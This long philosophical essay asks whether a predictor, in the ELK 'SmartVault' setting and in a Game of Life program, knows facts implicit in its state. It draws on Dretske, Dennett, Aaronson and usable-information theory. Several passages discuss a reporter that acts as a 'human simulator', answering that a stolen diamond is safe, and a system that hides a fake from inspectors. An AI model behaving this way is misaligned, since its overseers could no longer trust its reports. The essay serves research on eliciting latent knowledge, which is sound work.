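Elga and Rayo develop the idea with everyday cases. A telephone book sorted by number lists the same entries as one sorted by name, but hackers in the early 1980s prized the first kind because it let them quickly find out whose number they were about to ring. Jack immediately replies "She's the person in 23-H" when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but cannot produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. People who know how to spell "dreamt" can still fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo therefore describe an agent by a table that lists the information the agent can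 use at once for each kind of question or task. The agent need not have stored that information in advance, as long as it can produce it quickly.

For the predictor in the vault, such a table would have one entry for forecasting the video and another for answering the owner. The predictor's information about the theft would appear under forecasting, since the theft affects what the camera will show, but not under the owner's questions, which the predictor has no means of answering. Information that is available for one purpose but not another is close to what Christiano and colleagues mean by latent knowledge, and this idea is probably the view's most useful contribution. The reporter would make the predictor's information available for answering the owner without adding any information about the room.

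Dividing a mind into parts still leaves each part logically omniscient. But a chess player can have the rules and the position in mind together, for one task, and still not know the winning move. Soysal (2022) argues from such cases that it is ad hoc to posit a division behind every failure of deduction. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, require degrees of belief to be coherent within each part, and let obvious logical consequences become available as attention shifts. Bjerring and Tang (2023) show that obvious entailments then quickly add up to ones that may be hard to see. If somebody sees at once that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, coherence requires them to be at least as confident in *s*₂ as in *s*₁, and in *s*₃ as in *s*₂. They must then treat *s*₁ as entailing *s*₃, even if that entailment is not obvious.

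The Life program is a pure case of this because it uses one grid and one rule for a single task, so there is nothing to divide. Let *G*₀ be a statement of the exact grid at step 0, *G*₁ the same for step 1, and so on. Each statement follows from the one before by an easy application of the rule, so the program's confidence can never fall from one statement to the next. If it is certain of *G*₀, it must also be certain of *G*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which is the same absurd conclusion as before.

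Stalnaker has another example that suits the simulation better. A machine receives two whole numbers. Component A works out whether one of them is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Together, their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but Stalnaker says the machine has this information only implicitly, because it cannot act on it. He adds a component C, which combines the outputs of A and B and gives "odd" when exactly one of the numbers is odd. Without C, the machine gave different outputs for two even numbers and for two odd numbers, although both sums are even. With C, it gives the same output for both, and the information is accessible.

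The predictor corresponds to A and B, and the reporter corresponds to C. C is a single logic gate. A circuit that recognizes all 16 forms of the glider at one place on the Life grid needs 384 AND gates and 15 OR gates, plus inverters for the dead cells. This circuit is larger than C but does the same sort of job.

Stalnaker uses the machine to support the idea of divided belief states. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues instead that the machine has representations that no component has yet processed together, and that it need not be split into separate belief states. The paper also describes a machine that checks a pair of formulas at a time and can detect that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, but not that *s*₁ entails *s*₃. Coherence within a single belief state rules out this pattern. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) similarly holds that chess players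 who miss a move have all the information they need but have not put it together in a form they can act on.

This describes the Life program much better than the idea of a divided mind does. The program has every cell of the glider in one place, but no component turns their arrangement into an output. The drawback is that what the program can do now depends on how it processes its representations, and the set of worlds it leaves open does not describe that processing.

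### A fact about one moment

A defender can still say that the diamond is a much milder case than a theorem. Omniscience is absurd because deduction can take unlimited work. But the simulation has already computed the state of the room, and that state settles the answer. The reporter only has to check a description against a state it has in full.

Mathematics supports this contrast. A program can check whether some *k* cells on a grid of *N* cells stand in an easily tested relation by trying at most *N*ᵏ choices. A statement follows from some axioms if it is true in every structure in which the axioms hold, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every statement. Both kinds of question arise in Life. People can build general-purpose computers out of its patterns, so no method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever die out. But checking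 whether there is a glider at a given place now takes at most 400 comparisons. We readily say that someone looking at a chessboard knows that White has two bishops, even if she has not counted them, but not that she knows whether White can force a win.

The reply fails for facts about a single moment that are hard to extract. Suppose a slip of paper in the vault has a 617-digit number on it, the product of two large primes. The atoms of the ink determine the digits, and the digits determine the primes. Nothing remains to be simulated, and the number has the same prime factors in every possible world. Yet no practical method of factoring such numbers is publicly known. On Stalnaker's account, the simulation knows the primes just as it knows that the diamond is gone.

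Even easy facts raise a difficulty for this view if nobody has picked them out. Any selection from the 512 arrangements of a three-by-three square could define a kind of object, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, kinds, including the glider. The program's state determines for every kind whether the square contains an example, so this view implies that the program knows as much about any random selection of arrangements nobody has thought of as it does about gliders.

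Suppose the owner asks the reporter for the two primes on the slip of paper, and it replies that it cannot tell. Nobody would accuse it of withholding what the predictor knew. The same reply to a question about the diamond looks like a failure, although the atoms leave no alternative open in either case. A defender who wants to treat the two replies differently has to appeal to something besides the worlds that the simulation excludes, most obviously the amount of work left to derive each answer.

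## The view that it does not know, because nothing in it stands for the diamond

Some people hold that a system knows a fact only if something in it stands for that fact. This avoids crediting the vault simulation with knowing the two primes, because nothing in it stands for them. Nothing in it stands for the diamond either, so on this view it knows about neither. They accept that the simulation carries the information about the diamond, but deny that this amounts to knowing.

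### Information inside more specific information

Someone who glances at a playground may see all 27 children there but come away believing only that there were more than a dozen. Her eyes took in enough to determine the exact number, yet she does not know it. Fred Dretske gives this example in *Sensation and Perception* (1981), an excerpt from his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and explains it by distinguishing two ways a signal can carry a fact.

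A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no information about *s* beyond what follows from *s*'s being *F*. It carries that information in analog form if it carries something more specific about *s*, from which it follows that *s* is *F*. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its fact digitally. A photograph of the cup carries the same fact in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's size, shape and colour. These are not the usual meanings of "digital" and "analog", so a Life grid can carry a fact in analog form even though it consists of ones and zeros.

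Dretske illustrates the step from one form to the other with a speedometer that registers any of a hundred speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour. It is connected to a device that sounds one of four tones to show a learner which gear to use, for speeds of 0 to 14, 15 to 24, 25 to 49, and 50 or more. If all the speeds are equally likely, a reading of 43 carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The third tone, which then sounds, carries only log₂ (100/25), or 2 bits, because 25 of the hundred speeds produce it. The device has lost the difference between 43 and 32, and so has treated them as the same kind of thing. Dretske holds that a system has not classified or recognized anything until it discards information in this way. The pointer can register 32, but the system has no concept of a speed between 30 and 35, because none of its tones picks out that range.

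A child with sharp eyes may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, yet only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child needs to learn which of the differences she already sees to ignore, so a magnifying glass would not help her. Dretske also discusses monkeys that had learned to choose the larger of two rectangles, whatever their actual sizes, but found it extremely hard to learn to choose the middle one of three. On his reading, the monkeys take in that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, which together imply that B is in the middle. He concludes that if the monkeys cannot learn to respond to B's being in the middle, they do not know that it is.

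He finds experimental support in work by George Sperling, who showed people nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and found that they could identify only three or four. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone could determine which ones they identified, so information about the others must still have been available. This is good evidence that people hold information about more letters than they identify. It is weaker evidence that they didn't know the unidentified letters, since one could reply that they knew each letter well enough to name it if the marker pointed to it. The Life program is in a worse position than Sperling's subjects, because they could read letters but ran out of time, while the program has no means of reading a glider.

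### What the Life program discards

If all arrangements of a five-by-five patch are equally likely, a record of its cells carries 25 bits. Sixteen of the 2²⁵ arrangements have a lone glider in the middle, so the fact that there is one carries 21 bits. The other four bits specify which of the 16 forms it has. The grid therefore carries the fact about the glider in analog form. The program doesn't carry it digitally, because it has no state that is the same for all 16 forms and different for everything else.

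The circuit that recognizes a glider would supply such a state. Its 384 AND gates compare the patch with each of the glider's 16 forms. Each output comes on for only one exact arrangement, so it carries all 25 bits when it does. Dretske says this sort of template matching has very little to do with genuine recognition. The 15 OR gates then merge the outputs into one, which discards the four bits that distinguish the forms. On his account, these OR gates turn a match into a classification.

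The program does discard information elsewhere. Of the 512 arrangements of a three-by-three square, 140 make the middle cell live at the next step and 372 do not, and the program treats all the arrangements within each group alike. The 372 include all 16 forms of the glider and 356 arrangements that are not gliders. The program therefore sorts squares into kinds, but "glider" is not one of them, so the complaint is more specific than that the program is too simple to classify anything.

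Dretske does not think sorting is enough for knowledge. He says in a note that the speedometer and its tones neither see nor know how fast the car is going. In his 1983 summary of the book, *Knowledge and the flow of information*, he defines knowledge as belief produced by information, so a knower must be capable of belief. Adding a lamp that lit up for gliders would let the Life program sort them, but the program would still be incapable of belief.

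### Predicting a stockbroker without seeing an order

A defender of the simulation might say that only limited creatures need to discard information, and that a predictor that can follow every atom would be no worse off without kinds. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers a version of this objection that he credits to Robert Nozick. Suppose that immensely intelligent Martians predict human behavior from physics alone. They see subatomic particles rather than brokers and bids, and they can work out days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average.

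The Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with almost the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern.

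That pattern is useful for prediction. Dennett imagines a human and a Martian listening as Mrs. Gardner answers her telephone. She repeats that her caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away to avoid a crash. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no concept of beliefs and desires.

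In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says a pattern is real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anybody can find that description. His example is a noisy picture of black bars, which would look random to someone who saw the same data as hexadecimal digits. Gliders pass this test easily. Listing every cell of a 1000 by 1000 grid takes a million bits. If the grid contains only a glider, listing the places of the five live cells takes about 93 bits, and giving the glider's form and place takes about 24, once sender and receiver share a list of the 16 forms. So the glider is a real pattern whether or not anyone sees it, and a program with no means of finding it lacks something objective.

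Hilary Putnam made a related point about explanation in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could in principle deduce this from the laws of physics and the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam holds that such a deduction either is no explanation or is a terrible one. The peg does not fit the round hole because both objects are rigid and the peg is too wide, and this would be true even if they were made of something else. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies the same thought to an animal that seeks food in many ways. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so a chemist who explained each one would still miss what they have in common.

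The peg example supports this view less than the stockbroker example does. Someone who has deduced that the peg will not go through the round hole may not understand why, but she knows that it won't. The stockbroker example is about knowing the fact itself. To know that he has ordered 500 shares, one has to classify some movements as orders and others not, and a list of particle positions doesn't contain that classification. A simulation could run a thousand variations on his movements, but something would still have to recognize that he placed the same order in all of them.

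Dennett points out that his Martians could hardly communicate, or compete with a human at prediction, without treating one another as having beliefs, so they must have the concepts they fail to apply to human beings. He uses the Martians to show that beliefs are real patterns, not to show what a predictor can know. The vault simulation is a purer case because it does not have to model other agents and need not have any high-level concepts.

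### Rocks, recordings and go-karts

Alex Flint approached the problem from the physical side in a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). Suppose somebody points to a region inside a closed physical system and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this means at the level of physics. His series tests four definitions and finds a counterexample to each. Rohin Shah summarized them in a comment on the first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*:

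| Knowledge accumulates in a region when ... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the region comes to look more like its surroundings | A map in a computer's memory is a string of ones and zeros and looks nothing like the land |
| the mutual information between the region and its surroundings grows | Light leaves traces on the electrons of a rock, which thereby gains a lot of information about nearly everything around it |
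| the region has stable high-level states, such as the bits of a computer's memory, and their mutual information with the whole system grows | A video camera that records constantly would gain more knowledge than a person |
| its actions become more finely tuned to one particular environment | A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, and the ship sinks before anybody uses it |

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one can learn about one thing by examining another. The rock and the camera matter most for the simulation because they carry a great deal of information but seem to know little or nothing. In the comments, one reader defended the second definition by suggesting that the rock does contain knowledge of human affairs, since someone who studied its particles for long enough could recover that knowledge. Flint replied that he wants to find out what an AI system can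 act on, and that for this purpose information has to be ready for action.

With the fourth definition, Flint tries to say what readiness for action involves. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to work out the shape of the next turn. Suppose that just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The kart then does worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it has already begun to commit to turning right. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. It does equally well either way, so by this test it had no knowledge of the turn. Flint then fits the simpler kart with sensors and a hard drive that records everything they detect. It now carries more information than the first kart, but it still drives as it did before,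 so by the same test it still has no knowledge of the turn.

This result and the case of the sunken ship both support the view that information is not enough. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the ship's map was knowledge just because nobody used it. If knowing requires that something stand for the fact, the map qualifies, since it has a line for the coast. The kart's hard drive, which holds many readings but no entry for a turn, does not. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, offered an explanation less comfortable for this view: people count the map as knowledge because they expect somebody to be able to read it. If that is right, whether something stands for a fact depends partly on who might read it, and examining the inside of a system is not enough to settle the question.

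The comparison between a simulation and a recording is also limited, because the kart never uses its recordings, while the Life program uses every cell at every step. If somebody replaced the glider in the world with another pattern but left the program's grid unchanged, the program's forecasts would go wrong at once. By Flint's test, the program would therefore have knowledge of its world, but the test would not show whether that knowledge was about a glider or only about the cells that make it up.

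### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett supplied the best-known counterexample to the idea that knowing or believing a fact requires something that stands for it. In a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls hearing a designer of chess programs criticize a rival's program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The criticism was useful, since one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level, expressed that thought. The tendency came from how its many explicit instructions worked together.

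If the program really had this belief, then a system can believe something without having any part that stands for it. Dennett accepts that. *True Believers* defends the claim that a believer is simply a system whose varied behaviour one can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On his account, a system's organization can implicitly represent its environment. So although his Martian example seems to support the view that the simulation does not know about the diamond, he rejects that view's premise that a belief requires a part that stands for what is believed.

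The Life program may have a comparable tendency. Every lone glider on its grid moves diagonally, although no line of its code refers to gliders or diagonals, so someone might well say that the program thinks gliders move diagonally.

People who hold that the program knows nothing of gliders can reply that the chess program had a variable for its queen. It had every term needed for a rule about when to move it and lacked only the rule, whereas the Life program has no term for the glider itself. The belief attributed to the chess program is also a general policy, which showed in game after game. That makes it a poor model for the fact the reporter asks about, which concerns one object at one moment.

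A better reply uses Dennett's own standard. He considers the suggestion that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This lets us predict only that the lectern will stay put, which we already knew. The remark about the queen was more informative, because other programs play the same game without that weakness. Saying that the Life program thinks gliders move diagonally is more like the lectern case, because anyone who knows that gliders move diagonally and that the program computes Life correctly can already predict what it will do. This reply is not quite conclusive, since a person with only true beliefs about gliders would also give answers predictable from the facts. But the person could act on those beliefs in other ways, such as by building a trap for gliders or pointing one out.

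The SmartVault is a harder case than Life because it acts. But it chooses its plans by searching for videos that people will like. If a thief leaves a perfect fake and the video is identical to one with the diamond in place, the search rates a plan that allows the swap as highly as one that prevents it. The system as a whole therefore has no tendency to protect the diamond rather than something that looks like it. A system that hid the fake from inspectors, however they examined it, would tend to treat the two differently, and by Dennett's standard it would be hard to deny that it knew about the swap.

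Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs also explains why gliders matter more than the 10¹⁵⁴ kinds that one could define from the same nine cells. The rule is to attribute to a system the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. He says he does not usually learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room, though he could easily find it out. The diamond matters a great deal to its owner, but a program that only updates cells or atoms has no interests to which anything could be relevant.

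### What the reporter would add

In Dretske's terms, the reporter is a converter. It takes in the positions of some 10²² atoms and outputs a yes or a no, so it gives the owner far less information than the simulation holds. Yet it would create the knowledge rather than pass on existing knowledge. Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* calls information necessary for knowledge, and all the information about the room comes from the predictor. But a belief about the diamond first exists when the reporter answers, or perhaps only when the owner hears the answer. In this case, the predictor would hold latent information rather than what Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge.

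This is awkward for the owner, because if the predictor knows nothing about diamonds, a reporter that answers "I cannot tell" is no more at fault when asked about the diamond than when asked about the primes, although the two replies looked very different.

The view is a better guide to what the AI system itself might do. In the comments on his first post, Flint says that he would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, and might then switch it off. Videos of people stored on its drive would worry him less, even if they contained all the data needed to build that understanding. Similarly, a simulation that has never distinguished real diamonds from fakes is not hiding the theft from anyone, even though its state implies that the theft happened.

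The view also affects what to expect from training. The child who learns to recognize daffodils gets no new information about the flowers from her teacher, only names and corrections until she learns which differences to ignore. A reporter would have to learn about diamonds in the same way, from cases that people have labelled, but a human simulator would fit those labels just as well as a reporter that tracks the diamond. If the predictor already had a variable for the diamond, using it might be easier for the reporter than modelling human judgment. On this view there is no such variable, so the training has to teach the reporter to ignore how the room looks on camera, using only cases in which the camera was right.

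## The view that it knows to the degree that the fact is cheap to extract

Both of these views treat the diamond and the two primes on the slip of paper alike, since the simulation knows both on the first view and neither on the second. Another view distinguishes them by how much work it takes to extract each fact from the simulation's state. On this view, "explicit" and "implicit" are two ends of a scale, and the less work a fact takes to extract, the more fully the system knows it.

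### Speed instead of symbols

*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) proposes that information is explicit if a system can recover it in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the amount of other material to search. The paper bases its criterion on processing because it argues that our intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent. One such intuition is that a fact is explicit if we can point to the symbol for it, like a word on a page.

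Having a symbol for a fact doesn't always make the fact faster to extract. Suppose a Life program kept a register of gliders, with 10,000 entries in no particular order. It would have a symbol for the glider at (4, 10), but finding it could require going through all 10,000 entries. Checking the grid at (4, 10) takes at most 400 comparisons, however large the grid is. By Kirsh's criterion, this glider is explicit in the plain grid but not in the unsorted register. The register is faster for finding out whether there is a glider anywhere, because the program only has to check whether the register is empty, while a search of the grid takes longer the larger the grid is.

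A single lookup and 400 comparisons both take constant time, so the criterion puts them in the same class. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) instead treats explicitness as a continuous dimension and keeps a requirement about structure.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if you can infer everything in each from the other, and computationally equivalent if every inference is also as quick and easy from one as from the other. Davies's (2001) summary of the paper traces these definitions to work by Simon in 1978. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), they grew out of a dispute in psychology about whether the mind contains image-like representations.

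Diagrams index information by location, whereas sentences present it in sequence. A Life program could store its grid either way, and the two forms would be informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent. With one bit for each cell, the program can check whether a cell is live by looking in one place. With an unordered list of the coordinates of 30,000 live cells, it may have to read the whole list.

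### What an agent's own algorithm can answer

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) builds computation into the definition of knowledge. It divides an agent's state into data, ℓ, and an algorithm, *A*, which takes a statement φ and the data and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ if *A*(φ, ℓ) = "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ.

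The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Otherwise knowledge would be too easy, because for any single statement, either the algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or the one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer. An agent that could run both would still not know the answer unless it knew which one to use.

Nothing so far prevents an algorithm from outputting "Yes" when the statement is false. Halpern and colleagues therefore call an algorithm sound if it outputs "Yes" only when the agent's state rules out every alternative, and "No" only when it does not. An algorithm is complete if it never outputs "?". The human simulator is unsound because it answers that the diamond is safe when a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. A reporter that always answers "I cannot tell" is sound, but the owner needs one that is also complete for the questions she cares about.

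By this definition, the plain Life program knows nothing about gliders, since it has no algorithm that takes questions about them, but the program and a direct translator together do know about them. The definition does not itself provide a scale, and it doesn't measure how long the algorithm takes. We can get a scale by measuring how much we would have to add to the predictor before it gave sound answers. For a glider at a given place, the addition is a circuit of about 400 gates. For the primes, nobody knows what to add that would finish in a reasonable time.

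### Aaronson's case for counting the steps

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that our ordinary idea of knowledge depends on how long an answer takes to compute. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The expression "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" picks out exactly one number, and one can write a program that is guaranteed to find it, yet mathematicians would not call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests that this is because we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of 2^*k* − 1, but no similarly fast one that provably finds the next prime.

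An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size *n* of the problem, such as *n*². It is slow if that number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

Aaronson also uses an example of Stalnaker's. Most people can easily check that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can easily name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson argues that knowing an answer often means knowing how to answer a whole family of such questions in a reasonable time, and people can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

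This kind of know-how does not lead to omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed axioms for efficiently computable functions. Under one axiom, if *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are efficiently computable, so is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The smallest class of functions that satisfies all the axioms contains exactly those with a polynomial-time algorithm. An agent could therefore know how to compute every function that follows from the axioms and still be unable to compute most functions.

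If the owner proposes two primes and asks whether their product is on the slip of paper in the vault, the reporter can read the digits and multiply the primes. If she asks it to find the primes, the number of steps in the fastest known method grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of digits. The work of labelling the diamond's atoms grows only in proportion to their number. Aaronson claims only that complexity theory handles the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound. He does not think it has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

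### How much a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure in bits how much a particular reader can learn about *Y* from *X*. They describe the reader by a set *V* of models, each of which takes an input and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The cost of one prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average cost that any model in *V* can achieve when it sees *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

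*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, it can be much less.

The exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, is the standard example of a fact that some readers can use and others cannot. Let *a* and *b* be two independent fair coin flips. A linear reader computes a score, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, and uses the logistic curve to convert it into a probability that the exclusive-or is 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

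| *a* | *b* | Exclusive-or | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *c* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *c* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* |

The reader must give high scores to the two middle rows and low scores to the other two. But for any weights, the scores in each pair add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, so any improvement on one pair makes the other worse by at least as much. The reader therefore does best by setting every score to zero, which gives each answer a probability of one half and a loss of 1 bit. Guessing without seeing *a* and *b* gives the same loss, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

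A slightly larger reader can compute max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which equals the exclusive-or in all four rows. By scaling this up, it can bring its probability for the right answer arbitrarily close to 1. Its lowest loss is therefore 0, and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In Stalnaker's machine for working out whether a sum is odd, component C computes an exclusive-or, so a linear reader gets no usable information from A and B without C.

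A linear reader also cannot recognise gliders exactly. Suppose a cell is live in one of the glider's 16 forms and dead in another. Swapping that cell's state between the two forms gives patterns with four and six live cells, so neither is a glider, but their scores add up to the same total as before. If both gliders score above some threshold, at least one of the non-gliders must too. A network with 16 hidden units, one for each form, can recognise all of them exactly. The linear reader would still get some information about gliders from a mixture of gliders and random patches, because gliders have unusually few live cells. How much information is usable therefore depends on the patches being read as well as on the reader.

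*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can carry a lot of information about a fact but little usable information if it encodes the fact in a very nonlinear form. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have done better to ignore its input. Suppose someone who cannot see the vault puts the chance of a theft at 10%, and a convincing video lowers this to 1%. If the diamond is gone, the video provided log₂(0.01/0.1), or about −3.3 bits, of usable information.

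### A scrambled grid

The exclusive-or can also hide a whole grid. Suppose one Life program stores each cell as it is. Another stores the exclusive-or of each cell with a random bit, keeps the random bits in a second array, and draws new ones at every step. A linear reader can recover any cell from the plain grid, but it gets no information about any cell from the masked grid and the random bits together. A reader that can compute an exclusive-or can recover every cell from those two arrays.

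The second program would have to unmask its cells at each step to update them. But in 2009, as Aaronson mentions, Gentry announced the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A Life program could use such a scheme to update encrypted cells for a million steps, and would need the key only to draw the picture.

| What the reporter can read | Work to check one place for a glider |
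|---|---|
| The plain grid | at most 400 comparisons |
| The masked grid and the random bits | 25 exclusive-ors, then at most 400 comparisons |
| The encrypted grid and the key | decrypting 25 cells, then at most 400 comparisons |
| The encrypted grid without the key | around 10³⁸ operations at common security settings, by the best known attacks |

In every row, what the reporter can read determines whether there is a glider, the programs all draw the same picture, and none of them has a variable for the glider. So neither the view that they all know about the glider nor the view that none of them does can distinguish these cases. Most people would be somewhat inclined to say that the plain program knows about the glider, but hardly inclined to say that the encrypted grid does. Only the view that a program knows a fact to the degree that the fact is easy to extract explains that difference.

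Xu and colleagues say that decryption creates usable information, although no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with anything else. Halpern and colleagues similarly hold that someone without the key implicitly knows what an encrypted message says, but that this knowledge would probably be of no practical use. They also point out that a key can be counted as part of either an agent's data or its algorithm. This matters for the encrypted Life program, because the step that draws the picture has the key. A reporter can therefore decrypt the cells if it has access to the whole program, but not if it can read only the stored grid.

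### Epiplexity and the cost of doing without gliders

These measures concern the reader, while Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask what a predictor has to contain when its computation is limited. Among programs that finish within a time *T*, they pick the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure. The average number of encoding bits is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to an observer with that much time.

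They tested the idea on cellular automata simpler than Life, with a single row of cells where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row, and the data had little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data looked entirely random. Under rule 54, which produces gliders, the models kept improving with more computation, and the data had high epiplexity.

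A short program can simulate rule 54, but Finzi and colleagues argue that a model without enough compute to run every step needs a longer one. It has to learn shortcuts, such as which moving patterns occur and what happens when they collide. They describe the Game of Life in the same way, with a model learning about blocks, oscillators, gliders and guns, but they have not proved that Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

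In another experiment with rule 54, they compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. At small compute budgets, the direct models did better, and epiplexity rose with compute. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better and epiplexity fell abruptly. They think this is probably because these models could now apply the rule at every step.

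The plain Life program is past that drop. It has no variable for gliders because it has enough computation to predict without one, not because gliders are hard to find in its state. A predictor with less computation might need to represent gliders, and so know about them explicitly, even though its forecasts would be worse. Finzi and colleagues think that such a drop is unusual, and that simulating natural data from the basic laws of physics would take more computation than any physical observer could have. If so, a predictor of a real vault would have to use shortcuts, and some of them might involve objects.

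### Where to draw the line, and for which reader

Any line on the scale looks arbitrary. If a fact that takes 400 comparisons to extract counts as easy, it is hard to see why one that takes 4,000 should not, or 40 million. One can reply that no line is necessary, because the owner's complaint against a reporter that withholds a fact gets stronger as the fact gets easier to extract. For those who want a line, Aaronson offers a firmer one, between polynomial and exponential time. Which side a task falls on hardly ever depends on details of the machine, though whether it takes *n* steps or 2*n* may.

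However, this line concerns how work grows with the size of a problem, and a question about one slip of paper has a fixed size. Aaronson considers the same problem for chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore trivially polynomial. He answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide to what is feasible in practice. That is a reasonable answer for a theory of computation, but whether a single case counts as feasible is still a matter of judgment.

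An alternative is to count a fact as easy to extract if extracting it takes less work than the simulation has already done. Gliders and diamonds easily pass this test, but so do the primes. The usual formula for the fastest known method gives about 10³⁵ steps for factoring a 617-digit number, while simulating a one-carat diamond for one second takes about 10³⁷ updates of single atoms. Factoring the number would therefore add about one percent to the work. A defender could accept this result. We think of the primes as out of reach because our computers can't find them, but anybody who could simulate the vault atom by atom could also factor the number, and might fairly complain if the reporter did not.

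A more serious problem is that the measure depends on the reader. If the same two bits contain 0 usable bits for one reader and 1 for another, then a statement about how much the predictor knows is partly about the reader. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure makes assumptions about the reader explicit, and in the vault case one can specify the reporter and the computer it runs on. But a powerful enough reader can compute so much of the answer itself that the answer comes from the reader rather than the predictor. This is why researchers who train probes use control tasks to see what a probe can learn by itself.

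One could instead choose the predictor's own machinery as the reader, in the spirit of Halpern and colleagues. But the plain Life program uses only the number of live neighbours, so it cannot use a glider's shape. Saying that it knows about gliders to a high degree therefore requires an outside reader. This makes the scale a better guide to what the owner can reasonably expect from a reporter than to what the predictor knows.

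A test that takes little computation can also be hard to find. Suppose that a program stores its million cells in a shuffled order that never changes. Checking one place for a glider still takes at most 400 comparisons if the reader knows where the 25 cells are, and a list of their addresses takes only about 500 bits. A reader without the list would have to work out the addresses from examples. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information because it limits how long a model may run but ignores the time needed to find the model. They prefer a single limit on both. By that standard, the diamond takes little computation to detect partly because crystallographers have already worked out its structure, and a fact that the predictor encodes in an unfamiliar way could take a lot of computation to extract even if the final test were short.

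The length of the test matters as well as its running time. Detecting a glider takes one lookup in a table, and so does detecting a member of a random selection from the 512 arrangements of a three-by-three square. But specifying a random selection of 16 arrangements takes about 99 bits, while specifying the glider takes nine bits for one of its forms, plus a short instruction for generating the rest. Counting these bits along with running time gives a reason to treat gliders differently from the 10¹⁵⁴ kinds that nobody has thought of.

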